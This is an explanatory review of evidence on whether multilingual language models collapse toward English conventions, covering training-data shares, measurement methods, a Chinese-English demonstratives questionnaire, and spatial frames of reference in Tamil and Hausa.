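# English-centric defaults in multilingual language models: evidence that behaviour in other languages collapses toward English conventions

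## The claim and what would show it

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of them work in many languages, which differ in their conventions as well as their vocabulary and grammar. A convention is a regular preference among speakers for one wording, reading or way of answering where the language would allow another. A model has an English-centric default when it follows the English convention while working in another language whose speakers follow a different one.

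A school essay in Chinese by Meta's Llama 3.1 shows what this can look like. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) gave the model a Chinese prompt about a contest in clamping ping-pong balls. Near the end of its essay, the model wrote 胜利者被宣布出来, "the winner was announced". The line is grammatical, but Chinese writers use the passive much less than English writers do, and here it sounds overly formal. After extra training that favoured natively written Chinese, the model closed the essay with an active sentence saying that the fastest clamper won the championship. Because a single passive could be an accident, Guo and colleagues also counted how often the pattern of "he was named" (pronoun, auxiliary, verb) appeared. Per 40,000 three-word sequences, it appeared 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's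 Chinese.

Researchers have made similar claims about which object a model takes "that" to refer to, which side of a ball it treats as the front, and how it answers questionnaires on values. For people who use models in Chinese, Japanese or Tamil, the harm depends on the convention. A stiff passive matters little in one essay, but a misread instruction can send an assistant to the wrong object. Users may also fail to notice the English convention, because the output is grammatical. The annotators whom Guo and colleagues asked to rate naturalness found it hard to judge from individual texts.

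### Language shares in training data

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers tune it on instructions with sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for successful answers. A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for all its languages, so what it learns from English text can carry over to Chinese. This transfer helps with facts and arithmetic, but it may harm the model's use of Chinese conventions.

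English has by far the largest share of pretraining text. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a pretraining mix of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% multilingual tokens. Code is hardly English prose, so it may be fairer to compare the 8% with the 50% of general text, but the imbalance is still large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a similar multilingual share, roughly 7%, spread over 17 languages.

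Other developers use a smaller share, and scarcity of text does not fully explain why. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists 1.6% of training tokens as multilingual, which excludes text such as French scientific papers that the developers counted under science. They had 8.1 trillion multilingual tokens available and used 0.5 trillion. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Chinese-English Ling 2.0 models, gives one reason for limiting multilingual data. The Ling developers gave 4% of pretraining to about 30 languages and found that lower-quality data in some languages, especially Arabic or Japanese, could considerably hurt results on Chinese and English benchmarks.

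Even a deliberate effort to add data in one language may not change the proportions much. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers raised the German share, but only to 7.2% of the main pretraining phase. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest exception, a Swiss model whose pretraining data cover 1,811 languages and are about 40% non-English.

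Many developers don't publish the language breakdown of their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated it from model output in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026). They had each model generate 100,000 sequences without a prompt and identified the language of each. English made up 92.3% of the output from Llama 3.1, 74.9% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% from Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 43% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Japanese made up 4.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.4% of Qwen 3's output. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish the breakdown, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). The estimated rankings are therefore better supported than the exact percentages.

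Part of the non-English text is also translation. *K2-Horizon* lists translated question-and-answer data among its sources for languages without a dedicated corpus, and Guo and colleagues found no untranslated, openly available French dataset for instruction tuning. Translation leaves statistical traces, which linguists call translationese, even in a correct text, so a model can pick up English habits from pages written in French. All this gives a reason to expect a pull toward English, but showing that the pull exists requires evidence from models' behaviour.

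### Three findings that studies run together

A study may find that a model behaves differently from native speakers, that it behaves the same in two languages whose speakers behave differently, or that it differs from native speakers in the direction of the English convention. Only the last finding supports the claim of an English-centric default, but researchers sometimes infer such a default from uniform behaviour across languages. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) largely do this for the words "this" and "that".

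Suppose a sentence has two readings, A and B, and native speakers choose A 80% of the time in English and 30% in the Chinese version. Suppose also that three models answer the same items.

| | Chooses A, English prompt | Chooses A, Chinese prompt | Average miss | Share of the gap to English covered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 80% | 30% | – | – |
| 80/80 model | 80% | 80% | 25 points | 1 |
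| 55/55 model | 55% | 55% | 25 points | 0.5 |
| 30/30 model | 30% | 30% | 25 points | 0 |

All three models are perfectly uniform and differ from the native speakers by the same average amount, so neither measure distinguishes them. But only the 80/80 model has collapsed to English. The 30/30 model has done the reverse and answers English questions the way Chinese speakers answer Chinese ones. The last column separates the models by dividing each model's distance from the Chinese speakers by the distance between the two groups of speakers. This gives (80 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 1 for the 80/80 model and (55 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0.5 for the 55/55 model.

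The 55/55 model is hard to interpret. Its Chinese answers have moved halfway toward English and its English answers halfway toward Chinese, but 55% is also close to chance. Blending the two conventions and guessing would both produce this result. Further items can help separate the two explanations. For example, where Chinese speakers choose A 60% of the time and English speakers 90%, guessing moves a model's Chinese answers down toward 50%, while a pull toward English moves them up.

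An English-centric default does not require uniform answers across languages either. If a model chose A 80% of the time in English and 60% in Chinese, its answers would vary with the prompt language (the language of the question). But if Chinese speakers chose A 30% of the time, the model's Chinese answers would still differ from theirs by 30 points, in the direction of English.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

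With more than two possible answers, or with a whole vocabulary, a difference in percentage points no longer suffices. Several studies use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the distribution of the native speakers' answers, Q that of the model's, and M the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

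where the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log_2\frac{P(i)}{M(i)}$$

adds up, over all answers i, how much more or less often the answer occurs in P than in M, weighted by its frequency in P. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. (With natural logarithms the ceiling is about 0.69, so values from different studies may not be comparable.)

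For the Chinese speakers and the 80/80 model, P = (0.3, 0.7) and Q = (0.8, 0.2), so M = (0.55, 0.45). The two Kullback-Leibler terms are about 0.184 and 0.198, and the JSD is their average, about 0.19. For the 55/55 model, the JSD is 0.047.

A model that chose A only 10% of the time in Chinese would also score 0.047, even though it would have moved away from the English convention while the 55/55 model moved toward it. JSD between a model and native speakers therefore measures how far apart their answers are, but not the direction of the difference. A study can establish direction only by also computing the distance from the model's Chinese answers to the English speakers' answers, or by looking at the individual answers.

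### What a good test needs

The comparison above depends on the row for native speakers. A test needs a native-speaker baseline on the same items the model receives, both in the other language and in English, since otherwise the researcher is only assuming what the English convention is. Native speakers also vary among themselves, so Guo and colleagues compared separate sets of human-written Chinese texts with each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their word distributions was already 0.26, so only the amount by which a model's score exceeds 0.26 is informative.

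Whether the test items were translated also matters. Takase and Honda point out that benchmark developers commonly write questions in English and then translate them, which carries over English or Western concepts. For example, MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contains questions on US history and US law. In a study of conventions, a translated Chinese item may itself follow an English pattern, so a model that gives the English reading may be responding to the wording. Guo and colleagues avoided translation by taking 3,722 Wikipedia topics with entries in English, Chinese and French and comparing the models' text with what people had written in each language.

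Some studies cannot use that solution because they need sentences with the same meaning in both languages. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, built sentence pairs such as French *Je joue du violoncelle*, the native way to say "I play the cello", and *Je joue le violoncelle*, which copies the English pattern. They started from English sentences, which may bias the choice of meanings. But native speakers wrote the natural versions and rated them against the copies, and the main test keeps only pairs in which they preferred the natural version.

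Even a clear preference for the copy might only mean that the model knows too little French to reject any foreign pattern. A control language, meaning a third language used to test whether English influences the model more than other foreign languages do, can settle this. Nakai and colleagues wrote Japanese sentences that followed English patterns and others that followed German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese patterns. Models had more trouble telling the English-patterned sentences from native Japanese than they had with the others, a difference that weak Japanese alone would give no particular reason to expect.

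### Convention and accuracy

Scores on ordinary benchmarks do not answer any of this, because an accuracy test has right answers and a convention has only usual ones. Guo and colleagues give a clean example. On CMMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in Chinese, Qwen2 scored 80% and Llama 3.1 only 55%. Yet Qwen2's Chinese lay further from native writing, with a JSD of 0.37 between its word distribution and the human one, against 0.33 for Llama. Qwen2 "knows" more in Chinese and writes it less naturally. (Its larger distance does not show a stronger pull toward English. Guo and colleagues suspect synthetic training data.)

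English is also not always the language that models understand best. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) adapted an English comprehension test into 11 other languages and gave it to 40 native speakers per language and to three models from 2024 and early 2025. A typical item states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o scored an estimated 94% in Spanish and 82% in English; DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% in Italian and 75% in English. Grok-3 did as well in English as in its best other languages. The task makes a difference, though, as all four models in Takase and Honda's main comparison did best in English on school mathematics problems translated from English.

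So a model could understand Spanish better than English and still follow an English convention when it writes Spanish. In Japanese, however, the three models in the comprehension test scored only 51% to 59%, compared with 98% for native speakers. The questions were yes-or-no, so the models' scores were close to chance. If a model at that level departs from a Japanese convention, it may not have understood the sentence.

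## A questionnaire on "this" and "that" in Chinese and English

Demonstratives, words like "this" and "that", are useful for testing conventions because every language has them and what they refer to depends on where people stand, which writers seldom state. Wang and colleagues asked native speakers and five language models to interpret demonstratives in English and Chinese. They concluded that the models behave alike in both languages and default to English-centric reasoning. Their published tables are detailed enough for readers to check this conclusion.

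### Three plates of fruit

In a typical question, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each of them and one in the middle. Respondents take the role of Ava and read, "You say, 'Eat that plate of fruit.' Done!" They then choose which fruit is left from four options: the fruit near Ava, the fruit near Irie, the fruit in the middle, and "all of the above". They may pick more than one.

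Suppose a respondent picks "near Ava" and "in the middle". The missing plate is the one near Irie, so the respondent took "that plate" to mean the far one. The answer shows how the respondent understood "that" without a direct question about the word. "All of the above" makes no sense because one plate is gone, but Wang and colleagues included it to check whether respondents treat near and far as exclusive.

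Each scene has four versions, because either Ava or Irie can speak and the speaker can say "this" or "that". If "this" means near the speaker and "that" means far from the speaker, the answers should be as follows.

| Speaker and word | Plate eaten | Fruit left |
|---|---|---|
| Ava (the reader): "this" | near Ava | near Irie, middle |
| Ava (the reader): "that" | near Irie | near Ava, middle |
| Irie: "this" | near Irie | near Ava, middle |
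| Irie: "that" | near Ava | near Irie, middle |

The Chinese questions have the same structure, but the people at the table are Li Bing and Wang Ming, and the words are 这 (*zhè*, "this") and 那 (*nà*, "that").

Wang and colleagues wrote five everyday scenes with different verbs, such as eating, hiding and taking. They combined the four versions of each scene with four kinds of cue: a demonstrative alone ("that plate"), a pronoun alone ("my plate"), a demonstrative and a pronoun that agree ("this plate of mine"), and a demonstrative and a pronoun that conflict ("this plate of yours"). They split the resulting 80 questions per language into four sets of 20. Forty native speakers answered each set, so 320 people gave 6,400 answers across the two languages. They recruited the English speakers on Prolific and the Chinese speakers on Credamo, two online survey platforms, in November 2025.

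### How native speakers answered

Nearly everyone picked the middle plate and one end plate when given only a demonstrative. The table shows the share whose answer matched the rule above and the share who gave the opposite answer.

| Speaker and word | English speakers: rule / opposite | Chinese speakers: rule / opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: "this" | 76.5% / 17.5% | 84.5% / 10.5% |
| Reader: "that" | 81.5% / 18.5% | 52% / 44.5% |
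| Other person: "this" | 62.5% / 37% | 86% / 9.5% |
| Other person: "that" | 64% / 33.5% | 53% / 45% |

English speakers kept the two words apart, but when the other person spoke, about a third of them answered as if they were still speaking themselves. Chinese speakers followed the speaker's viewpoint on *zhè* whoever was speaking, but they split almost evenly on *nà*. (The running text of the paper attaches the 81.5% and the 52% to the wrong options, an error that remains in the version Wang and colleagues published in July 2026. The table of answers is right, and the other statistics in the paper follow from it.)

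To summarise the pattern, Wang and colleagues use a symmetry index, which they borrowed from research on how people walk. In the first of two conditions under comparison, let x be the share who answer "near Ava and middle" and y the share who answer "near Irie and middle". Let x′ and y′ be the same shares in the second condition. Then

$$SI=\frac{|x-y'|+|y-x'|}{x+y+x'+y'}$$

The index is 0 when the two conditions are mirror images, and Wang and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as symmetrical. For English speakers who say "this" or "that" themselves, x = 17.5, y = 76.5, x′ = 81.5 and y′ = 18.5, so the index is (1 + 5)/194 = 0.031. For Chinese speakers, the index for the same comparison is (34 + 32.5)/191.5 = 0.347. When the speaker changes and the word stays "this", Chinese is the more symmetrical language, with an index of 0.013 compared with 0.173 in English. Wang and colleagues conclude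 that English speakers separate near from far well but switch viewpoint less well, and that Chinese speakers do the reverse.

However, people who answered by tossing a coin would also score a perfect 0 on this index, because they would give the two answers equally often in every condition. The lowest value in the study, 0.008, comes from Chinese speakers interpreting *nà* from the two viewpoints. Their answers were close to an even split in both conditions, so the low value is hardly evidence that they switch viewpoint well. The 86% who followed the other person's viewpoint on *zhè* are better evidence.

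When Irie said "my plate", 18.5% of English respondents answered as if she meant Ava's, compared with 2% of Chinese respondents in the matching condition. "My" can only refer to the speaker, so these answers look like slips or inattention. Similar slips could explain up to half of the 37% who misinterpreted Irie's "this". The two groups also came from different platforms, so part of the difference may come from the samples rather than the languages.

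### Why models chose "all of the above"

Wang and colleagues tested the model versions available on 15 November 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (12 November), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June), DeepSeek V3.1 (21 August) and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max (29 September). Each model answered every question ten times and gave a brief reason. Each percentage for a model is therefore based on 50 answers about only five scenes.

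The models' answers were far from those of native speakers, with mean Jensen-Shannon divergences ranging from 0.30 to 0.66. They were closest when the reader was the one saying "this".

Much of the gap between the models and native speakers comes from the answer "all of the above". With a demonstrative alone, no more than 1% of native speakers chose it in any condition. Qwen3 Max chose it in 76% to 84% of its English answers and 54% to 74% of its Chinese ones, depending on the condition. GPT-5.1 chose it less often, but still in 18% to 46% of answers across the two languages.

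Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models do not treat near and far as mutually exclusive. They acknowledge that a model might choose the option out of caution, but reply that a model that falls back on a general strategy for puzzles has missed what the question is about. Their reply seems a fair criticism of the models, but it does not show that demonstratives are the cause.

The questions with only pronouns, such as "my plate" and "your plate", help show whether the demonstratives caused the problem. Gemini still chose "all of the above" in 42% to 56% of its English answers to these questions, about as often as with "this" and "that", so the cause seems to be the question format. Qwen3 Max's rate dropped to between 2% and 12% in English, so the demonstratives did matter for that model.

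How often a model chooses "all of the above" also depends on details of the test. In a pilot on 20 of the questions, Claude chose it in 43% of English answers when the prompt cast it as a household robot and in 68% under the instruction that Wang and colleagues later adopted. Under that instruction, Gemini chose it in 7% of English answers in the pilot but in at least 30% in every English condition of the main study. Wang and colleagues describe the differences between prompts as small and inconsistent. Shifts of more than 20 points within English make it risky to interpret a gap of ten or twenty points between languages.

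### Do the models answer alike in both languages?

Gemini's answers are the main evidence for uniformity. Across the four versions of the question, 64%, 58%, 40% and 38% of its English answers matched the rule in the first table, compared with 68%, 62%, 40% and 44% of its Chinese answers. These figures include answers that named the right end plate but left out the middle one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit this description. When the other person said "this", Claude chose "near the reader and middle" in 48% of its English answers and 0% of its Chinese ones. 60% of its Chinese answers named only the fruit near the other person, which implies the opposite reading. When the reader said "this", another option also fell from 48% in English to 0% in Chinese, but that change was mostly in form, since Claude named the same end plate in Chinese and left out the middle one.

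Wang and colleagues cite Claude as an example of uniformity on questions where the demonstrative and pronoun agree, describing its answers as nearly identical across languages, at 94% and 94%. In their tables, however, both figures are for English, from two versions of the question. The Chinese figures for those versions are 62% and 100%.

GPT-5.1 also differs sharply by language when the demonstrative and pronoun clash, as in "this plate of yours". Between 70% and 95% of native English speakers go by the pronoun, depending on the version, as do between 94% and 100% of native Chinese speakers. GPT-5.1 went by the pronoun in 70% to 92% of its Chinese answers but only 6% to 28% of its English ones. Both people and the model go by the pronoun more often in Chinese, but the difference is much larger for the model.

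So the finding of uniformity holds for Gemini only on the questions about demonstratives, and partly for GPT-5.1 on the same questions, but not for the models in general.

### Do the answers lean toward English?

Uniform answers alone would not show that English is the source. Wang and colleagues infer that it is because the models, like English speakers, do better from the reader's viewpoint than from the other person's, and do so in both languages. In the abstract, they state that models default to English-centric reasoning, but in the discussion of results they say only that an English-oriented way of reasoning "is possible".

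They report the symmetry index for people but not for models. The model rows below are a calculation from their table of answers.

| | "this" vs "that", reader speaks | "this" vs "that", other speaks | "this", reader vs other | "that", reader vs other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Chinese speakers | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 in English | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
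| GPT-5.1 in English, with single-plate answers | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Gemini in English, with single-plate answers | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gemini in Chinese, with single-plate answers | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

When scored with the same formula as people, GPT-5.1 in English has the profile of Chinese speakers. It would be odd to conclude from this that the model thinks in Chinese when asked a question in English. Gemini has the profile of English speakers in both languages, which at first sight supports Wang and colleagues.

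But the index is a poor guide for models because it excludes "all of the above" answers. GPT-5.1 scores 0.41 because it chose the expected pair of plates in 72% of cases after "this" and only 30% after "that". Chinese speakers also score high, but because many of them take *nà* to mean the near plate. GPT-5.1 never interpreted "that" this way in this condition in English. Single-plate answers distort the result too, as the two rows for GPT-5.1 show. Gemini has the English profile because it chose "all of the above" more often when the other person spoke, whereas English speakers have it because some of them interpret the other person's words from their own position.

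When the other person says "this plate", 37% of English speakers take it to mean the plate near themselves, compared with 10% of Chinese speakers. A model with an English-centric default should therefore choose the plate near the listener too often in Chinese. The next table again counts single-plate answers.

| Other person says "this" (English / Chinese) | Plate near the speaker | Plate near the reader | "All of the above" |
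|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 62.5% / 86% | 37% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70% / 72% | 0% / 0% | 26% / 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% / 40% | 0% / 2% | 58% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% / 0% | 16% / 60% | 12% / 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10% / 10% | 4% / 10% | 40% / 68% |
| Qwen3 Max | 0% / 0% | 2% / 4% | 76% / 70% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini almost never make the English choice in either language. Claude makes it often in Chinese and seldom in English, the opposite of the human pattern. DeepSeek and Qwen choose a single plate too rarely to support a conclusion.

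The answers for "that" give the claim more support. When the reader says "that", 82% of the English speakers who choose an end plate choose the far one, compared with 54% of the Chinese speakers. In Chinese, GPT-5.1 chooses the far plate in 95% of such answers and Gemini in 97%. These shares are based on only 20 and 32 answers, but both differ from the Chinese speakers' share in the direction of English, and both are higher than the English speakers' share.

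A simpler explanation for both results is that GPT-5.1 and Gemini follow the textbook definition of "this" and "that" in both languages. When they commit to an answer, they nearly always treat "this" as near the speaker and "that" as far from the speaker, whoever is speaking. Chinese and English speakers both depart from this definition, but in different cases. The models may have learned it from English text, but the questionnaire can't show whether they did.

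### Speaker-centred and listener-centred demonstratives

Wang and colleagues connect their human results to an old debate in linguistics. On the speaker-centred (or egocentric) account, people choose demonstratives by how near something is to the speaker. Diessel and Coventry (2020), in *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, point out that this nearness depends on how the speaker thinks of the situation, not on physical distance. A speaker can say "here on my leg" and also "here in London".

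On the listener-centred (or sociocentric) account, the listener's position and attention also matter. *This and That Revisited* (Peeters and Özyürek, 2016) gives the example of Turkish, where speakers use *şu* for something the listener is not yet looking at and *o* for something the listener already sees. Wang and colleagues argue that both tendencies exist, and that English leans toward the first and Chinese toward the second.

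The labels do not fit the data well. "Speaker-centred" means centred on whoever is speaking, so Irie's "this plate" should be the plate near Irie. Chinese speakers gave that answer more often than English speakers did. An English respondent who picks the plate near Ava relies on her own position as a listener, which the speaker-centred account does not predict.

A larger study of how people choose demonstratives supports only half of the contrast between the languages. In *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints*, Coventry, Gudde and colleagues (2023) tested 874 speakers of 29 languages, who believed they were in a memory experiment. Participants sat at a long table, pointed at a coloured shape and named it with a phrase such as "this black cross". The experimenter varied the shape's distance and sat either beside or opposite the participant.

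In every language, including English and Mandarin, speakers used one word mainly for things within reach and another for things beyond it. On average, 74% of uses of the "near" word fell within reach. The listener's position affected word choice in eight languages, including Mandarin but not English. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, although the effects were small. Mandarin speakers used the near word more often for a shape at middle distance when the listener sat opposite.

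The weak contrast between near and far in Chinese does not reappear in speech. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto et al., 2026) reuses these data and measures how far speakers' choices lay from an even split, which scores 0. At 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75 metres, the values were 0.46, 0.32 and 0.48 for Chinese, compared with 0.20, 0.30 and 0.39 for English. Mandarin speakers were therefore, if anything, more decided in their choices than English speakers.

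Both findings could be true, because choosing a word while pointing at an object differs from interpreting a written word without a gesture. Coventry and colleagues note that English "that" can serve as a neutral word at any distance, and that nobody knows how many other languages have such a word. If *nà* is more neutral than "that", Chinese readers would have good reason to split over the three plates. The Chinese convention in Wang and colleagues' baseline would then reflect how people read without context, rather than how Chinese distinguishes near from far.

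How often speakers take a listener's viewpoint also varies with the task. Gudde, Collier and Coventry (2026), in *Spatial Demonstratives and Perspective Taking in English and Japanese*, repeated the memory experiment but let the participant and experimenter take turns placing the shapes. Japanese has three demonstratives: *kono* for things near the speaker, *ano* for things far away, and *sono*, which can mean either a middle distance or near the listener. When a shape was near a listener sitting opposite, participants used *sono* 36% of the time in the original experiment and 44% in the turn-taking version.

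English speakers changed less with the listener's position. In the original experiment, they used "this" for the far shape about equally often whether the listener sat beside them (9%) or opposite, next to the shape (10%). In the interactive version, the figures were 6% and 11%. *This is for you* (Rocca, Wallentin and colleagues, 2019) had reported a similar shift toward a partner's space among Danish speakers. Speakers of the same language also differ a good deal. Of 34 Japanese participants in the original experiment, five always used *sono* for a shape near the listener opposite and 16 never did.

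The results of 37% in English and 10% in Chinese come from one kind of written scene. The gap might be narrower or wider in another scene, such as one where the characters cooperate more. A language model should therefore be tested on the same items as the native speakers, as Wang and colleagues did, and a claim about the languages in general needs more than one type of scene.

### Pictures and languages with three demonstratives

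No one seems to have directly replicated the questionnaire, and the five models are now about a year old. The closest later test, by Watanabe and colleagues, used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They recreated the memory experiment in computer-generated pictures, with a disk at 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres, and asked four open models to describe it in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They compared the probability that a model gave to each demonstrative with how often native speakers had used it, rather than counting answers.

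Only two of the 15 model-language combinations that the researchers could score, Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese, came closer to native speakers than an even split would. In Japanese, people switched from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk moved away, but at every distance Qwen3-VL 32B preferred *kono* and the other three models preferred *sono*.

This does not look like a pull toward English. A speaker who carried the English contrast into Japanese would use one word for the near disk and another for the far one, but these models never changed their preferred word. Qwen3-VL 8B is an even clearer case. In English, it came very close to native speakers at the two longer distances, where people mostly say "that". Chinese speakers also mostly switch to the far word, but the model stayed almost entirely with *zhè*, so carrying over its English usage would have improved its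 Chinese.

The models may have failed partly because they misread the pictures. They named the colour and shape correctly in only 12 to 50 of the 60 pictures, depending on model and language, and Watanabe and colleagues analysed only those. The researchers also used a single prompt, which they wrote in English and translated with Google's Gemini. The Japanese and Korean translations included only a near and a far word, so the researchers added the third by hand.

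Models have trouble with demonstratives in English too. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models and 120 native English speakers on scenes of two characters at a table with four identical objects. They had to choose what one character would say, such as "I prefer this one" or "You prefer that one". People were right 83% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4o, was right 70.2% of the time. The gap was smaller for "mine" and "yours", on which another 120 people scored 93% and the best model scored 85.7%. Giving the models step-by-step instructions nearly closed the gap for "mine" and "yours" but not for "this" and "that".

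A model that handles "this" and "that" badly in English has no reliable English convention to apply to Chinese. The same problem affects a companion study of multimodal models. *This One or That One?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) reports accuracies of about 2.33% in Chinese and 1.83% in English on questions that require a change of viewpoint. These scores are too close to zero to show whether the models follow the Chinese convention or the English one.

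## Ambiguous scenes and sentences: which reading models choose

The questionnaire on "this" and "that" compared English with only one other language. It is easier to show that a model shifts toward English by testing several languages that each differ from English in their own way, because a model that follows English in all of them will differ from the speakers of each language in a different way. Researchers have made such comparisons for two ambiguities: which side of a ball counts as its front, and who was on the balcony in "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony".

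### Three ways to give a ball a front

A frame of reference is a system of directions for saying where something is. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south. An intrinsic frame uses the parts of an object, so something "in front of the car" is near its headlights. A relative frame uses a viewer's position, so "in front of the car" means between the viewer and the car, whichever way the car is pointing.

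A ball has no front of its own, so a speaker who uses a relative frame has to give it one. Suppose a red ball lies on the far side of a blue one. English speakers treat the blue ball as if it were facing them, so the red ball is behind it, but they keep left and right as they see them (the reflected convention). Speakers of Hausa, a West African language, usually treat the blue ball as if it faced the same way they do, so the red ball is in front of it (the translated convention). Tamil speakers rotate all the directions by 180 degrees, as if the blue ball were a person facing them. The red ball is behind it, as in English, but a ball that the speaker sees to the right of the blue one is described as being to its left (the rotated convention).

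| Where the viewer sees the red ball | English (reflected) | Tamil (rotated) | Hausa (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the blue ball | behind | behind | in front |
| Nearer than the blue ball | in front | in front | behind |
| On the viewer's left | left | right | left |
| On the viewer's right | right | left | right |

Tamil differs from English only on left and right, and Hausa only on front and behind.

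### Images, probabilities and the error score

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMFORT, a test of these conventions that uses images of simple 3D scenes. In some scenes, a red ball circles a blue one in steps of 10 degrees. In others, a basketball circles an object that has its own front, such as a car, a horse or a laptop, while a woman stands nearby as a possible listener. Each prompt pairs one image with a question such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?"

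Models tend to answer yes too often, so the researchers worked with probabilities instead of counting answers. They took the probability of "Yes" as a share of the probability of "Yes" and "No" together,

$$p=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

and stretched these values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They then compared each stretched value $\hat p$ with a target,

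$$\lambda(\theta)=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

where θ is the angle between the ball's actual position and the position that the question describes under a given convention. The target is 1 for a ball exactly where the question puts it, 0.5 for a ball at right angles to that, and 0 for a ball on the opposite side. The error is the root mean square difference between the two,

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-\lambda_i)^2}$$

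which the researchers multiply by 100. They calculate it once for each convention, and the lowest error marks the convention that the model's answers fit best.

Random answers scored about 46. Even a good model will not get near 0, because a firm yes or no always misses the 0.5 target for a ball at the side. On the four main positions (front, behind, left and right), a model that gave firm, correct answers under the reflected convention would score 35.4 for that convention and 57.2 for each of the other two.

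In English, six of the nine models tested on the ball scenes clearly fitted the reflected convention best. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, had an error of 27.4 for reflected, 49.7 for translated and 55.5 for rotated. The other three models, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference.

### GPT-4o in Tamil and Hausa

Lee, Zhang and colleagues compared languages using only GPT-4o, because the open models were weak in other languages or had done badly in English. They machine-translated the questions into 109 languages and kept only the images with the ball in one of the four main positions.

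| Prompt language | Reflected | Rotated | Translated | Speakers' convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | reflected |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | rotated |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | translated |

In both Tamil and Hausa, GPT-4o's answers fit the English convention best and the local convention worse than random answers would.

GPT-4o's errors are less clear-cut in Tamil and Hausa than in English, which might mean that it has partly picked up the local conventions. This can be checked by subtracting the table's columns, which shows how strongly GPT-4o prefers the English reading on each pair of direction words. Each score is an average over all four words, and the reflected and rotated conventions agree on "in front of" and "behind", so the difference between their errors comes entirely from "left" and "right". Likewise, the difference between the reflected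 and translated errors comes entirely from "in front of" and "behind".

| Prompt language | Left and right | In front and behind |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Tamil | 14.8 (speakers differ from English) | 10.7 |
| Hausa | 15.1 | 12.0 (speakers differ from English) |

GPT-4o seems to answer less reliably in Tamil and Hausa, but it shows no sign of using either language's convention. If it had partly learned the Tamil convention, its preference for the English reading should drop most on left and right, where Tamil and English differ. It drops by 31% on those words and by 40% on front and behind, where the languages agree. In Hausa, the preference drops by 33% on the words where Hausa and English differ and by 30% where they agree.

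### How well the human conventions fit the test

This is better evidence of direction than the demonstratives study provides, but the choice of images weakens it. The multilingual test used the scenes with cars, horses and laptops, not the balls, and the questions did not state a viewpoint. Speakers can describe positions relative to such an object's own front (the intrinsic frame), so the conventions for balls may not predict what Tamil or Hausa speakers would say. GPT-4o did not use the intrinsic frame either, with errors of 52.0 in Tamil and 54.0 in Hausa for that frame.

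No Tamil or Hausa speakers answered the questions. The human conventions come from earlier linguistic work, including a 1982 study of Hausa by Clifford Hill. Hill reports that Hausa also allows the English reading of front and behind, although speakers favour it less and may find it confusing. Conventions can shift through contact with another language. Lee, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which native speakers of Indigenous languages used the reflected convention more in their own language if they were more proficient in Spanish. Tamil speakers who use English every day might have shifted too, so a new baseline would be worth collecting.

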